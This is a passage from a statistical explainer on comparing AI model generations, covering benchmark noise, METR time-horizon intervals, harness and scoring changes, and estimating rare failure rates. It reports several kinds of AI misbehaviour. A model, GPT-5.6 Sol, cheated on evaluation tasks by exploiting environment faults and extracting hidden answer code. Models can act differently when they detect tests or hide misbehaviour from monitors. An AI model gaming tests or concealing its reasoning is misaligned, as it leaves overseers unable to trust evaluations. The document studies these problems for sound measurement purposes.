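The exact minimum made little difference to the results. Lowering it from 20 points to 15 raised the share of changed SuperGPQA questions from 13.2% to 13.6% for the first upgrade, and lowering it to 10 didn't raise the share further. At that level, the significance test was stricter than the minimum, as on the 500-question benchmark. With 50 answers from each model, a rise from zero correct answers to seven (14 points) has a p-value of 0.0125, which is usually too high to count as significant after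 controlling the false discovery rate.

The percentages don't apply to benchmarks in general. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models often gave inconsistent answers and rejected others, including MMLU-Pro, because too few questions could show a change. Their IFBench results also use strict scoring, which counts small formatting errors as failures.

Cacioli found a similar pattern in small open-weight models by applying the Reliable Change Index to 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, 306 questions reliably improved and 254 deteriorated. Cacioli then shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many changes chance would produce. The 95th percentile was 299 in each direction. The improvements just exceeded it but the deteriorations did not, so Cacioli concedes that chance could have produced that many deteriorations.

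But the shuffle doesn't seem to have tested for noise. The paper calls it a block-level permutation, and the results suggest that it kept each question's ten answers together and swapped the labels of the two versions. A question that had changed would then still count as changed, and only the direction would be random. Deciding the direction by coin toss for each of the 560 changed questions gives a 95th percentile of 299, which matches the published figure. Improvements and deteriorations could then never both exceed the limit of 299, because they add up to 560. Xu and Wu's method of shuffling individual answers avoids this problem.

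On half of the Qwen questions that changed reliably, accuracy moved by 90 percentage points or more, for example from nine correct answers out of ten to none. Random variation would hardly ever produce changes that large, so the Qwen deteriorations may be more likely to be real than the calibration suggests.

The results for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are harder to interpret because the published counts conflict. The paper reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations among the 952 questions that could show a change. It also says that 11.0% of all 2,000 questions improved and 10.3% deteriorated, or about 220 and 206 questions. The 952 questions are a subset of the 2,000, so their counts can't be higher. The discrepancy matters because only the larger counts exceed the 95th percentile for Llama, which was 229.

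Both studies show that an evaluator can learn little about individual questions from one answer per model. When Xu and Wu drew a single answer from each model, 232 of the 457 reliable changes showed no difference, and another 18 appeared to go in the wrong direction. In Cacioli's comparison of single answers for the Llama pair, 83 of the 329 apparent changes were not reliable.

Cacioli recommends publishing the share of questions that reliably changed alongside the average, and suggests that three answers per question are enough. Three may be enough to separate easy questions from hard ones, but not to show that any particular question has changed. Even a complete reversal, from three wrong answers to three right ones, has a p-value of 0.10 on Fisher's test. A complete reversal needs five answers from each model to reach a p-value below 0.01, and smaller changes need more.

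## How can model generations be compared when their scores differ in noise or were measured differently?

In the running example, both models answered the same 500 questions under the same conditions, with almost equal standard errors. Comparisons between model generations are rarely this closely matched. The new model's score may be much noisier than the old one's, or the evaluator may have changed the tasks, software or scoring since testing the old model.

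### Where unequal noise comes from

The standard error of a score p on n questions, √(p(1 − p)/n), depends on the score. On 500 questions, it is 2.2 points for a model that scores 50%, 1.0 point at 95% and 0.4 points at 99%, so the measurement seems to get more precise as scores approach 100%.

A benchmark score measures ability less precisely as it approaches 100%. The standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of questions and p is the proportion answered correctly. With 500 questions, it rises from 0.09 at 50% to 0.21 at 95% and 0.45 at 99%, where the estimate depends on just five wrong answers. Progress also looks slower near the ceiling. If three generations score 80%, 92% and 97%, the gains are 12 points and then 5, although the log-odds rise by about the same amount each time.

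Some well-known benchmarks have few informative questions left for leading models. Before its main experiment, *What Aggregate Scores Miss* screened benchmarks by giving three OpenAI models 30 random questions from each, ten times. A question counted as informative if at least one model got it right between 10% and 90% of the time. Only 2 of the 30 questions from MMLU-Pro were informative, compared with 8 from GPQA Diamond and 21 from the hard part of Omni-MATH. The same problem can occur with small models. Cacioli excluded 52% of the MMLU-Pro questions for the Llama pair and 67% for the Qwen pair because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong.

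Broken questions lower the ceiling further. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. In a January post on the method's limits, METR (2026) points out that broken tasks could cap every model's score at 98%. The task length measured at a 99% success rate would then be zero for every model. Measuring performance at that level would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths.

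Noise also differs when evaluators run models different numbers of times. Suppose that an old coding agent's score had a standard deviation of 3 points over three runs, and its successor's had a standard deviation of 1 point over twelve. The classic t-test assumes that both agents are equally variable and pools the two standard deviations, which gives the difference a standard error of 0.96 points. Welch's t-test keeps them separate:

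√(3²/3 + 1²/12) = 1.76 points

A difference of 2.1 points would be significant under the classic test, but Welch's test would require about 7 points because three runs give a poor estimate of how much the old agent's scores vary. If the evaluator had run the old agent eight times and the new one seven, with the same standard deviations, the standard error would be 1.1 points and the required difference about 2.6. Roughly equal numbers of runs are therefore a good default.

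### Thresholds that follow the noise

A fixed threshold has a different false-alarm rate for each pair of models. The table shows the results of reporting every change of at least 3 points in either direction, along with the thresholds given by the rules in the previous section.

| Standard error of the difference | False alarms with the 3-point threshold, if nothing has changed | Change needed for p < 0.05 | Change needed to show a true gain above 2 points |
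|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.3% | 2.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 2 points | 13% | 3.9 points | 5.3 points |

The 3-point threshold is strict for the first pair, which was measured precisely, and lax for the second, which is noisy. Among 50 unchanged pairs of each type, it would probably produce no false alarms for the precise pairs but about seven for the noisy ones. A reader who saw only the reported changes would conclude that the noisily measured models had changed most.

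A threshold based on each pair's standard error keeps the false-alarm rate constant, but the evaluator also needs a minimum change size. That minimum should be the same for all pairs, since the number of questions on a test doesn't affect how large a change users care about. The last column of the table combines a 2-point minimum with a margin that grows with the noise.

Noise also varies within a benchmark, and Cacioli's single cut-off for all questions does not account for this. When Cacioli estimated noise separately for each level of difficulty, more questions counted as reliably changed, so the single cut-off may be cautious overall.

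Cacioli suggests a hierarchical Bayesian model as one remedy. It treats the questions as members of a common population and estimates how much they vary, so ten correct answers out of ten don't count as proof that the AI model never fails. The same approach works for groups of tasks or for several AI models. However, it pulls unusual results towards the average, including the sudden jump by a new AI model that an evaluator wants to notice.

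### Interval widths in METR's time horizons

For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each AI agent several times on a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to the results that shows the agent's chance of success falling as tasks take skilled people longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

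The table compares the 95% intervals for four models. The first two intervals come from METR's (2026) January release of version 1.1 of the suite, and the third comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 95% interval | Width | Upper bound ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170–729 minutes | 559 minutes | 4.3 |
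| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5–66 hours | 61 hours | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5–55 hours | 46.5 hours | 6.5 |

The interval for Opus 4.5 is about 105 times as wide as the one for GPT-4 when measured in minutes, but the two are equally wide when measured as ratios, each with a standard error of roughly half a doubling. Setting the threshold in doublings therefore removes most of the apparent difference in noise.

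Equal ratios between time horizons still don't guarantee equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and estimated how hard each task is for them. Difficulty barely increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

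The intervals for the two newest models in the table are wider even when expressed as ratios, because the suite has too few tasks that are hard for them. Lee explains that METR needs tasks a model can solve to bound its ability from below, and tasks it can't solve to bound its ability from above. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its upper bound is much further from the 12-hour estimate than its lower bound. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that the width of the interval depends mostly on tasks of the length at which the model succeeds about half the time. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more.

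Running each task more times doesn't reduce the noise in a score much. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, more than 90% of the variance left after METR's six runs per task would come from the choice of tasks.

New hard tasks help reduce the uncertainty. Version 1.1 of the suite increased the number of tasks that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, and the interval for Opus 4.5 shrank from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the others.

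On 8 May 2026, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. On 20 November it published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite contains much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Such tasks extend the range of the measurement but also change what it measures.

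### How a few results can move a horizon

METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures at all task lengths, so failures on easy tasks can affect the estimate for hard ones. In March, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's curve with all results on tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The original failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

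The opposite can happen too. According to *How to game the METR plot*, another forum post, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. It had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

Individual tasks also matter more for the newest models. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, usually changed a model's 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The main cause was a handful of machine-learning tasks that the model did especially well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

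One improvement is to give all models the same slope, so that a few odd failures can't change the shape of one model's curve. METR tested this against a range of alternatives by leaving out groups of tasks and predicting the results, and the shared slope predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed its advantage over METR's standard method, then improved on it by replacing the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Their fullest version is a hierarchical model in which each task has its own difficulty, related tasks tend to be harder or easier together, and repeated runs of one task count as partly redundant.

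### Overlapping intervals and shared errors

In January, METR's interval for GPT-5's time horizon ran from 117 to 480 minutes, and its interval for Opus 4.5's ran from 170 to 729. The heavy overlap doesn't show that the models are equally capable, because the intervals include uncertainty about whether METR happened to choose unusually easy or hard tasks, and both models attempted the same ones. Easier tasks would raise both horizons and leave their ratio roughly unchanged.

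Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 1.5 times GPT-5's (320 minutes compared with 214). The interval for that ratio depends on how strongly the errors in the two estimates are correlated. The calculation below treats the errors as normally distributed on a scale of doublings.

| Correlation between the errors | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 to 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 to 2.1 |

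Only the last row would show that Opus 4.5 has the longer horizon, and readers can't tell from the published intervals which row is closest. METR calculates each model's interval separately, by repeatedly resampling the tasks and refitting the curve. To compare two models, an evaluator should use the same resampled tasks for both and calculate the ratio of their horizons each time. METR publishes the data needed to do this.

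Errors in the human completion times can also affect all models alike. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through METR's analysis, which widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting the human attempts that failed raised horizons by 28 to 47%, so the ratio between two models' horizons would change by at most about 15%. AI wrote practically all the code for this forum post, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could distort comparisons between old and new models.

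Errors shared by all models don't always cancel out when the models are compared. METR found that about 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. With that much noise, the tasks listed as longest are probably shorter on average than listed. Old models fail those tasks anyway, so the error hardly affects their horizons, but it inflates the horizons of new models that succeed. METR's rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40% with the standard curve, but changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5 little. METR stresses that the size of this correction is very uncertain.

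### When the analysis or scoring changes

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software mistakenly penalised steep curves. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Anyone who compared a figure saved in February with one published in April would have mistaken part of this correction for a change in AI capability. METR avoided the problem in its own series by applying the fix to the earlier models' scores as well.

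How cheating was scored had a much larger effect on the result for GPT‑5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. Sol exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run with the same type of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
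|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that Sol is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview under this rule. If cheating counts as success, Sol's horizon is more than 20 times as long as Opus 4.6's. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

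None of the three rules measures what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task properly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that determine the horizon. The three rules would give similar results for a model that rarely cheats. An evaluator should therefore calculate the change between generations under each reasonable rule and call it undecided if the conclusion depends on the rule. The wording of prompts and task instructions matters too, because METR believes it can affect how often models cheat.

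Smaller scoring choices can also create or remove a decline. The IFBench score fell 3.9 points from GPT‑5.5 to Sol under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points under loose scoring, which corrects a fixed set of formatting errors before checking whether the answer follows the instructions.

| Model | Strict score | Loose score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.4 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| GPT‑5.5 | 64.6% | 69.8% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 60.7% | 69.8% |

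The loose scores here are the published strict scores plus the answers that failed only on format. For a company whose software reads the model's output, the decline is real, because a badly formatted answer can break the program. A person reading the answers might notice no difference. The evaluator should choose the scoring method before the comparison, based on who will use the result, and publish both scores if readers have different needs.

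In 2023, the choice of questions caused a similar dispute. Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT‑4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Every number in their test was prime, so a model with no mathematical ability would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "not prime". Narayanan and Kapoor tested composite numbers too and argued that GPT‑4 had mostly switched its default answer.

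The original researchers then repeated the test with both types of number, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, the figures Cacioli cites. This was still a large decline, to about the level of guessing, so the switch in default answers explains much of the original result but probably not all of it.

### When the harness changes

In January, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To check the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks in both.

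| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The average change was small, but it differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 13 times GPT‑4o's in Vivaria and 27 times in Inspect. Part of the difference between those ratios is noise between runs. In paired tests across the tasks, GPT‑4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, which suggests that those two were sensitive to the prompts or tools. On the new tasks, each of the three models that METR ran in both harnesses had almost the same horizon in Vivaria as in Inspect.

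All five Inspect results fell within the Vivaria intervals, but this is weak evidence that the harness made no difference. Those intervals are wide mainly because they account for uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks, and both harnesses used the same tasks. METR acknowledges that the intervals overstate the variation between runs. Comparing each model's results under the two harnesses, task by task, is a much more sensitive check.

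### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose that two generations each comply with 6% of the harmful requests they identify as real and 1% of those they identify as tests. If the old model detects 10% of the test requests, its measured compliance rate is 5.5%. If the new one detects 60%, its measured rate is 3.0%. A large enough test would show a statistically significant improvement of 2.5 points, although nothing had changed for real users.

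METR noticed that Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment and had substantial situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious. It says it could become more worried if future models show much less misbehaviour, because they may have learned to avoid detection. A fall in measured misbehaviour could therefore mean that models misbehave less or that they hide it better.

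Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests resemble real use and by recording how often each model writes in its chain of thought (the reasoning before its answer) that it might be in a test. If the new model does this much more often, evaluators can compare the two generations on the requests where neither did. This only partly solves the problem, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and the remaining requests may be easier or harder than the rest. It also depends on developers not training models in ways that make their written reasoning less honest. METR praises OpenAI for not training Sol against its chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

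### Bridging old and new measurements

An evaluator who changes how models are measured needs a way to compare the old results with the new ones. If only the scoring or the analysis has changed, the evaluator can apply the new method to the old model's stored answers and compare the results with the new model's. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* published all its responses partly for this reason, since commercial models can change or disappear.

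A new harness or new tasks require new runs. The safest method is to run the old model and its successor on the same new harness and tasks, so that no scores need converting. For version 1.1 of its suite, METR reran 14 of the 33 models with earlier estimates. Some of the others were no longer publicly available or needed major changes to the harness. METR tested an early GPT‑4 and o1‑preview on the new tasks before their developer retired them, but had to use the old harness.

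The results show why rerunning matters. METR had removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −0.63 |
| GPT‑4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +0.10 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +0.23 |
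| GPT‑5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +0.15 |

Opus 4.5's horizon is 1.5 times as long as GPT‑5's when both are measured on the new suite, but it would look 2.3 times as long if Opus 4.5's new result were compared with GPT‑5's old one. The average change between suites over all seven models is close to zero, but the estimates fell for the two oldest models and rose for the five newer ones, so no single conversion factor fits them all. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

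When the old model is no longer available, the evaluator can keep some of the old tasks in the new test and compare the two models on those. About 100 of METR's tasks carried over unchanged. Common tasks also reveal whether the new instrument is harder or easier, but only approximately, because some of them shift more than others. The resulting uncertainty is the linking error. PISA, the international survey of 15-year-old students run by the OECD, repeats some questions from one round to the next and includes a linking error when it compares rounds:

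SE(change) = √(SE(old)² + SE(new)² + SE(link)²)

Suppose a change of harness makes some common questions easier and others harder, with a standard deviation of 10 points across questions. With 25 common questions, the linking error is 10/√25, or 2 points. For the closely matched pair in the running example, including this error raises the standard error of the 3-point gain from 1.3 to 2.4 points, so the gain is no longer significant. To reduce the linking error, the evaluator would need more common questions, since adding questions that appear only in the new version wouldn't reduce it.

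Models tested on both instruments can also link the two sets of scores. METR had not rerun Grok 4 on the new suite by January. Grok 4's horizon on the old suite was 109 minutes, with an interval from 48 to 235. The horizons of the five newer models in the table were an average of 0.30 doublings higher on the new suite, so a rough conversion gives Grok 4 about 134 minutes. The conversion adds an error of about 0.23 doublings, which combines the standard deviation of the five changes (0.21 doublings) with the uncertainty in their average.

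The converted interval runs from about 57 to 315 minutes, only slightly wider than the 59 to 288 without the linking error. The same linking error would matter much more in a paired comparison, where the errors from the choice of tasks mostly cancel. The linking error is likely to be underestimated if the missing model differs from those in the link. A link based on the five newer models would have converted GPT‑4's horizon poorly, because it moved in the opposite direction from theirs.

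## How many trials does it take to detect a change in a rare failure?

Developers often test a model for a dangerous failure thousands of times without seeing it once. If the model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). That chance drops to 5% when np reaches about 3. Seeing no failures in n trials therefore rules out failure rates above about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

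Benchmarks of ordinary size are large enough to detect fairly common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 299 clean trials rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, so AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts are enough for that. But a model that fails once in 10,000 trials would pass all 520 about 95% of the time. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) consider uses that need a success rate of 99.999%. By the rule of three, establishing that rate takes about 300,000 clean trials.

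Clean trials, those without a failure, are weaker evidence that a model has improved. Suppose the old model failed once in 100 trials and the developer hopes the new one fails half as often. By the same paper's formula, 138 clean trials only double the odds in favour of the lower rate, and it takes 458 clean trials to multiply those odds by ten.

A reported zero is hard to interpret without the number of trials. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs, so a true rate as high as about 1 in 930 is still plausible. It also cites OpenAI's system card for GPT‑6 Astra, which reports a share of 0.0% and states that the model made no attempt to get around an automatic review. Without such a statement, the 0.0% could be the result of rounding,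 since up to four failures in 10,000 trials would also round to 0.0%.

Even a published number of trials may not fit the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in developers' reports. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed the model 30 attempts at each, while Google allowed 5 to 30 depending on the task's complexity. An evaluator can't treat these numbers as counts of independent trials.

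### Exact intervals for a handful of failures

The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact binomial interval, avoids the normal approximation. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which a count at or below the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the rate at which a count at or above the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time.

For rare failures in many trials, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer and needs only the number of failures. If an evaluator expects λ failures, the probability of seeing exactly x is e^(−λ)λ^x/x!. The exact Poisson limits follow from the same two conditions.

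| Failures observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

Dividing the limits on the count by the number of trials gives the interval for the rate. Four failures in 10,000 trials are compatible with any rate from 1.1 to 10.2 per 10,000. The upper limit for zero failures is 3.7 rather than 3 because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.

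The lower limit is zero whenever the evaluator sees no failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that raising it above zero can take an exceedingly large number of samples when the true rate is small. Precision depends much more on the number of failures than on the number of trials. OpenAI ran a deception monitor on o1's responses to 100,000 prompts and flagged 0.17% of them, or about 170, which is enough to estimate the flagging rate to within about 15%. That margin doesn't account for false flags or for deception the monitor missed.

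### Comparing two small counts

Suppose the old model fails once in 10,000 trials and the new one fails four times in the same number. This fourfold difference could be chance. If the two models had the same failure rate, each of the five failures would be equally likely to come from either model, like five coin tosses. At least four of the five would come from the new model 6 times in 32, or 19% of the time. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.38. The 95% interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from 0.4 to 197.

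If both models get equal numbers of trials, the same calculation shows how many times the new model must fail for the increase to be significant at the 5% level.

| Failures by the old model | Failures needed from the new model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 10 | 23 |

An evaluator planning a test can work out the number of trials per model from

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

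where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates, and the two constants again stand for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The variance of a single trial, p(1 − p), is almost equal to p when p is small, which is why the rates themselves appear in the numerator. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 trials per model. By then, the evaluator expects about 24 failures from the old model and 47 from the new one. An exact test needs slightly more.

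Larger rises take far fewer trials to detect. Detecting a tripling from the same starting rate takes about 78,000 trials per model, and detecting a tenfold rise takes about 11,000. But if the starting rate is 1 in a million, detecting a doubling takes more than 23 million trials per model.

Showing that a rare failure has not become much more common takes about as many trials as detecting that it has. If both models fail once in 10,000 trials on average, an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling requires about 260,000 trials per model, enough to expect about 26 failures from each.

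A paired comparison reduces the number of trials needed only if both models tend to fail on the same queries. When every query has a tiny chance of failure, the two models will hardly ever fail on the same one, so pairing helps very little. Choosing harder prompts reduces the number more. If the evaluator finds prompts on which the old model fails 1% of the time, about 2,300 trials per model are enough to detect a doubling. However, the result applies to those prompts, and the failure rate in ordinary use may have changed by a different factor.

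### A minimum ratio and a minimum number of cases

For a rare failure, neither a ratio nor a number of extra cases is by itself a good threshold for reporting a change. The table shows three possible changes.

| Change in the failure rate | Ratio | Uses per year | Extra failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 3 in 10 million | 3 | 1 million | 0.2 |
| From 1 to 3 in 10 million | 3 | 10 billion | 2,000 |
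| From 1.00 to 1.05 in 10,000 | 1.05 | 10 billion | 50,000 |

A rule based only on the ratio would treat the first two rows alike, while one based only on extra failures would put the third row first. But the third row's 5% rise could easily come from a slightly different mix of test prompts, and multiplying any such bias by 10 billion gives thousands of predicted failures that may never happen. Detecting a true 5% rise from this rate would also take about 64 million trials per model.

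The minimum should therefore require both a relative and an absolute increase, such as a doubling of the rate and at least a stated number of extra failures per year. That number depends on the harm, and might be 1,000 for a mistake users can correct and well below one for a failure that could kill many people. The evaluator also has to update the expected number of failures as use grows. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million would happen about 2,500 times a day.

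A minimum-effect test can set its minimum as a ratio between the two failure rates. If the old model failed 10 times, it would take about 40 failures by the new model to show that the rate has more than doubled, compared with 23 to show that it has risen at all.

### When a single case is enough

Suppose a new model gives working instructions for a nerve agent once in 10,000 trials, and the old model never did in as many. The p-value for the comparison is 1, so there is no statistical evidence of a rise, but the evaluator should still report the case.

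One reason is that a single case refutes a claim that the model never does something. If a company's argument for releasing the model depends on that claim, the argument fails, whatever the rate. The other is expected harm. One failure in 10,000 trials gives a lower limit of about 1 in 395,000 for the rate. If 2,500 messages a day resembled the test prompts, the model would fail about twice a year at that limit and about 90 times a year at the best estimate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) likewise observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that for high-stakes risks even one failure can be catastrophic.

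The report should describe the case as something the model has done, not as an increase. It should also give the number of trials, because a developer who runs a hundred times as many will find more cases in an equally safe model. Without that number, single-case reporting would reward companies for testing less. As with any other threshold, the evaluator should decide in advance which kinds of failure are severe enough to report from a single case.

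Rerunning the query that failed takes little effort and helps show whether that query regularly causes the failure. If it fails again in 30 of 100 runs, it does, and anyone who sends it can expect to trigger the failure within a few attempts. If it never fails again in 1,000 runs, the original failure was probably a rare chance event that other queries could produce too.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

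Queries differ greatly in how likely they are to cause a failure, and Jones and colleagues use this to forecast failures that have not happened yet. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be 1 in 1,000 for a query that the model has refused every time so far. For a specific harmful sentence, they calculate the probability directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word in it.

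The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of very large and very small observations, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten scores and extend it, so they can test 900 queries and estimate the highest score among, for example, 90,000.

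They tested the method on Claude models using generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given probability were more accurate, off by a factor of six or seven on average.

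The method assumes that test queries resemble real ones and that the test set already reaches the straight part of the tail. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that when these assumptions fail, the forecast tends to overestimate risk, but it underestimates risk when the test set happens to miss a rare group of very dangerous queries. They also found that the shape of the tail in about a million real chat conversations varied widely between risk measures and sample sizes, so one straight line is unlikely to suit every failure.

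### Breaking one rare event into commoner ones

A one-in-100-million event can be treated as four steps in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100. Splitting methods estimate the probability of each step separately and multiply the results. The researcher starts with many random samples, scores how close each one is to a failure, discards the low scorers and copies the rest. The researcher then makes small random changes to the copies so that they differ, and repeats the process with a higher cut-off until some samples fail.

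Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, did this with a model's activations, the internal numbers it uses to calculate the next word. They tested 256 target words or word fragments that small models produce with a probability between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities on about 4.3 billion random inputs, so the rarest targets occurred only about four times.

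Their method was less biased than its strongest rival, which tended to overestimate, but the rival did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. An evaluator who fears missing a danger might prefer an estimate that is usually too high. The new method also assumes that a fitted distribution describes the model's activations well, and the researchers traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit.

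Liu and colleagues instead reallocate samples while the model is writing. At several points in each response, they group the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in failure, then generate more continuations from the groups that seem likelier to fail and fewer from the rest. They weight each text to correct for this uneven sampling, so poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but still right on average.

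On a small story-writing model, direct sampling gave a probability of 1.24 in 100,000 for a toxic story. One of the best versions of the method averaged 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 repetitions of 14,336 samples each. Such a close match is partly luck, because the direct estimate came from only 13 toxic stories in about a million samples, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000.

### Measuring a less safe version of the model

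Safety training makes failures rare, but developers usually still have less safe versions of the model in which failures are common. Importance sampling draws responses from one of these versions and weights each failure by how much less likely the safe model is to write it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create the less safe version by shifting the model's activations towards harmful answers. Their estimates match direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

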